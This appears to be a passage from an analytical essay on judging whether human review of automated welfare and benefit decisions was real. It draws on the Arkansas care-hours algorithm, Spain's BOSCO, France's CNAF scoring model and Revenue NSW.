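Arkansas is a good test of the inference because people there did look at the cases. The state pays for carers who help disabled and older people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on a nurse's answers to a long assessment and set their hours by group. Many lost hours, and Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state. The litigation exposed errors in a software company's code for the algorithm. It handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which mostly gave people too few hours, and it failed to account for problems caused by diabetes. In 2018 a state judge struck the system down, though on the grounds that the state had not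 properly consulted the public before adopting it.

A nurse had assessed the people affected by the cerebral palsy error and recorded their condition, so the error alone does not show that nobody looked at their cases. The nurse could no longer set the hours of care herself, so she could have noticed that a woman who needed help to eat had been given too little care and been unable to change it. She might also have thought the low figure was a deliberate cut, because the state had just changed its rules.

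If an obvious error survives, either nobody noticed it or nobody who noticed it could get it corrected. The promised review fails in both cases, but the remedies differ, because giving an inattentive reviewer more power would achieve little.

Staff complaints can show whether reviewers missed an error or noticed it but could not correct it. Reviewers who noticed but could not act usually tell someone, so their messages to supervisors or the software's help desk should mention the error long before any lawsuit. If the operator's records contain 40 such messages, the reviewers were paying attention but lacked the power to act. If there are none over two years, inattention becomes more likely, unless staff had learned that complaining was useless. A requester can ask for the dates when someone first reported a fault and when the operator fixed it.

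BOSCO's errors fit neither explanation. An electricity company employee who saw a widow refused could not tell that the result was wrong, because BOSCO gave no reason, and could not have changed it either. A persistent error is evidence of inattention only if the reviewer had the information to recognise it.

### Which version, and what happened outside it

An operator may release code that it no longer uses. CNAF refused for years to publish its current model, so critics analysed older versions while it scored claimants with a newer one. It released the current code on 15 January 2026, according to SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). SAF, a lawyers' union in a coalition challenging the algorithm in court, also says that an internal CNAF study from 2025 acknowledged discriminatory effects. In Spain, Civio asked in 2018 for the code then in use. If the ministry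 supplies today's version, that code may no longer contain the instructions that refused widows.

A requester can ask for the version history and the date each version went live. Outsiders can also test the code against known decisions, for example by having 100 claimants share their details and decision letters. If the released code reproduces 97 of the outcomes, it is probably the version in use, or close to it. If it reproduces only 60, either the version is wrong or something outside the code affects the result. Rucker and Armstrong similarly checked their formula against the productivity scores of Cigna's doctors.

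Source code doesn't show everything that people did. A workflow that never waits for an officer proves that the system didn't require one, but staff may still have phoned a claimant and restored her payment by hand. Polish counsellors influenced profiles through the answers they entered, which the scoring rules would not have shown. When a system handles thousands of cases a day, such interventions can't have reached more than a few, so the missing waiting step is still strong evidence that nobody reviewed the rest.

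A workflow that requires an officer's approval is much weaker evidence for the operator than a workflow without that step is against it. At Revenue NSW the system waited for an officer's approval, but the traffic lights the officer saw showed whether the software had followed its own rules. Even a far better design would not establish whether the officer had considered the case. A program could keep the "approve" button locked until the officer had opened every document in the file, but she could open them all in ten seconds. If the program logged each opening, the log would show how quickly she had done so.
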